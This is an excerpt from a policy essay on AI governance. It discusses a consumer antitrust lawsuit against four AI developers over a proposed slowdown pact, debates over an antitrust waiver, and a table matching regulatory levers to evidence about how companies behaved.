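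On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

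The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss. If ten million subscribers paying $20 a month each lost 5% of the value for a year, the loss would be $120 million, and the companies could owe $360 million. The plaintiffs would first have to prove that the companies reached an agreement, rather than independently agreeing with the same essay, and that progress slowed because of it. The slowdown may be hard to prove, because METR found that Anthropic had sped up. But a company that won the case by showing that it never slowed down would do some harm to its reputation. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

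Critics of the waiver have good arguments that the companies don't need one. Each may pause alone, as Anthropic did, without breaking antitrust law. They may also lobby together for a rule that binds everybody. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Companies can ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In 2014 the Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law if companies did it properly. Officials could probably say the same about sharing some safety research.

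Amodei's side can answer the last two points. Assurances from the Department of Justice don't stop private citizens from suing, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* needed nobody's permission to sue. Congress passed a narrow exemption in 2015 that let companies share information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for safety conversations would be easy to defend, but one for agreements about how fast to build would be much more dangerous, because it would let the companies decide how much competition their customers get.

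Critics such as Hanley and Rao think the request serves the companies themselves. This is plausible, since an agreement to slow down would tend to preserve the companies' positions in the race, and Karpf notes that Anthropic, the company in front, had just been profitable for two quarters in a row. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita makes a similar point more mildly: companies may support common rules to relieve pressure on themselves rather than out of concern for the public. But companies can gain from good rules too, as carmakers did when every rival had to fit seat belts.

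The companies' motives probably matter less than whether anyone can check what they do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it. If Alder breaks a truce with Birch, it gains a week's lead if Birch notices within a week, but six months if it can work in secret that long. Evaluators with the same access as employees could shorten that period of secrecy by reporting what each company is building, without any agreement between the companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that such checks slow the race during development but can make it less stable in the final stage, when one company is close to breaking away.

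An antitrust waiver that lets companies coordinate is the policy that depends most on the structural account. If a company could have slowed down alone, it does not need a waiver, and the prospect of one gives it an excuse to wait until Congress acts.

### Matching the lever to the evidence

The choice of policy depends mainly on whether companies under the same pressure behaved alike and whether the one that failed could have acted differently. If they behaved alike but could have acted differently, the likely cause is a shared bad habit. The remedy is then a standard set from outside the industry, since letting the companies coordinate may only reinforce the habit. When outsiders know neither of these things, which is common in AI, the sensible policies are those that produce evidence and are easy to reverse.

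| What companies under the same pressure did | Did the one that failed have room for choice? | Example | Levers to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently | Yes | OpenAI didn't pass on its May warning | Damages, fines, public suits, duties on named people |
| Behaved differently | Little, because it was further behind | Uber cut its second operator while Waymo had stopped relying on drivers to take over | Minimum tests for everyone, and damages large enough to make a lagging company wait |
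| Behaved alike | Yes | Developers didn't check that their hacking tests were offline | A common standard with independent auditors, and courts that don't accept industry custom as a defence |
| Behaved alike | Little or none | Perhaps a slowdown of a year or more | Approval before release, common limits on computing power, an agreement under government supervision |
| Unknown | Unknown | Most decisions about how long to test a model | Whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports, outside evaluators, court orders to disclose files |
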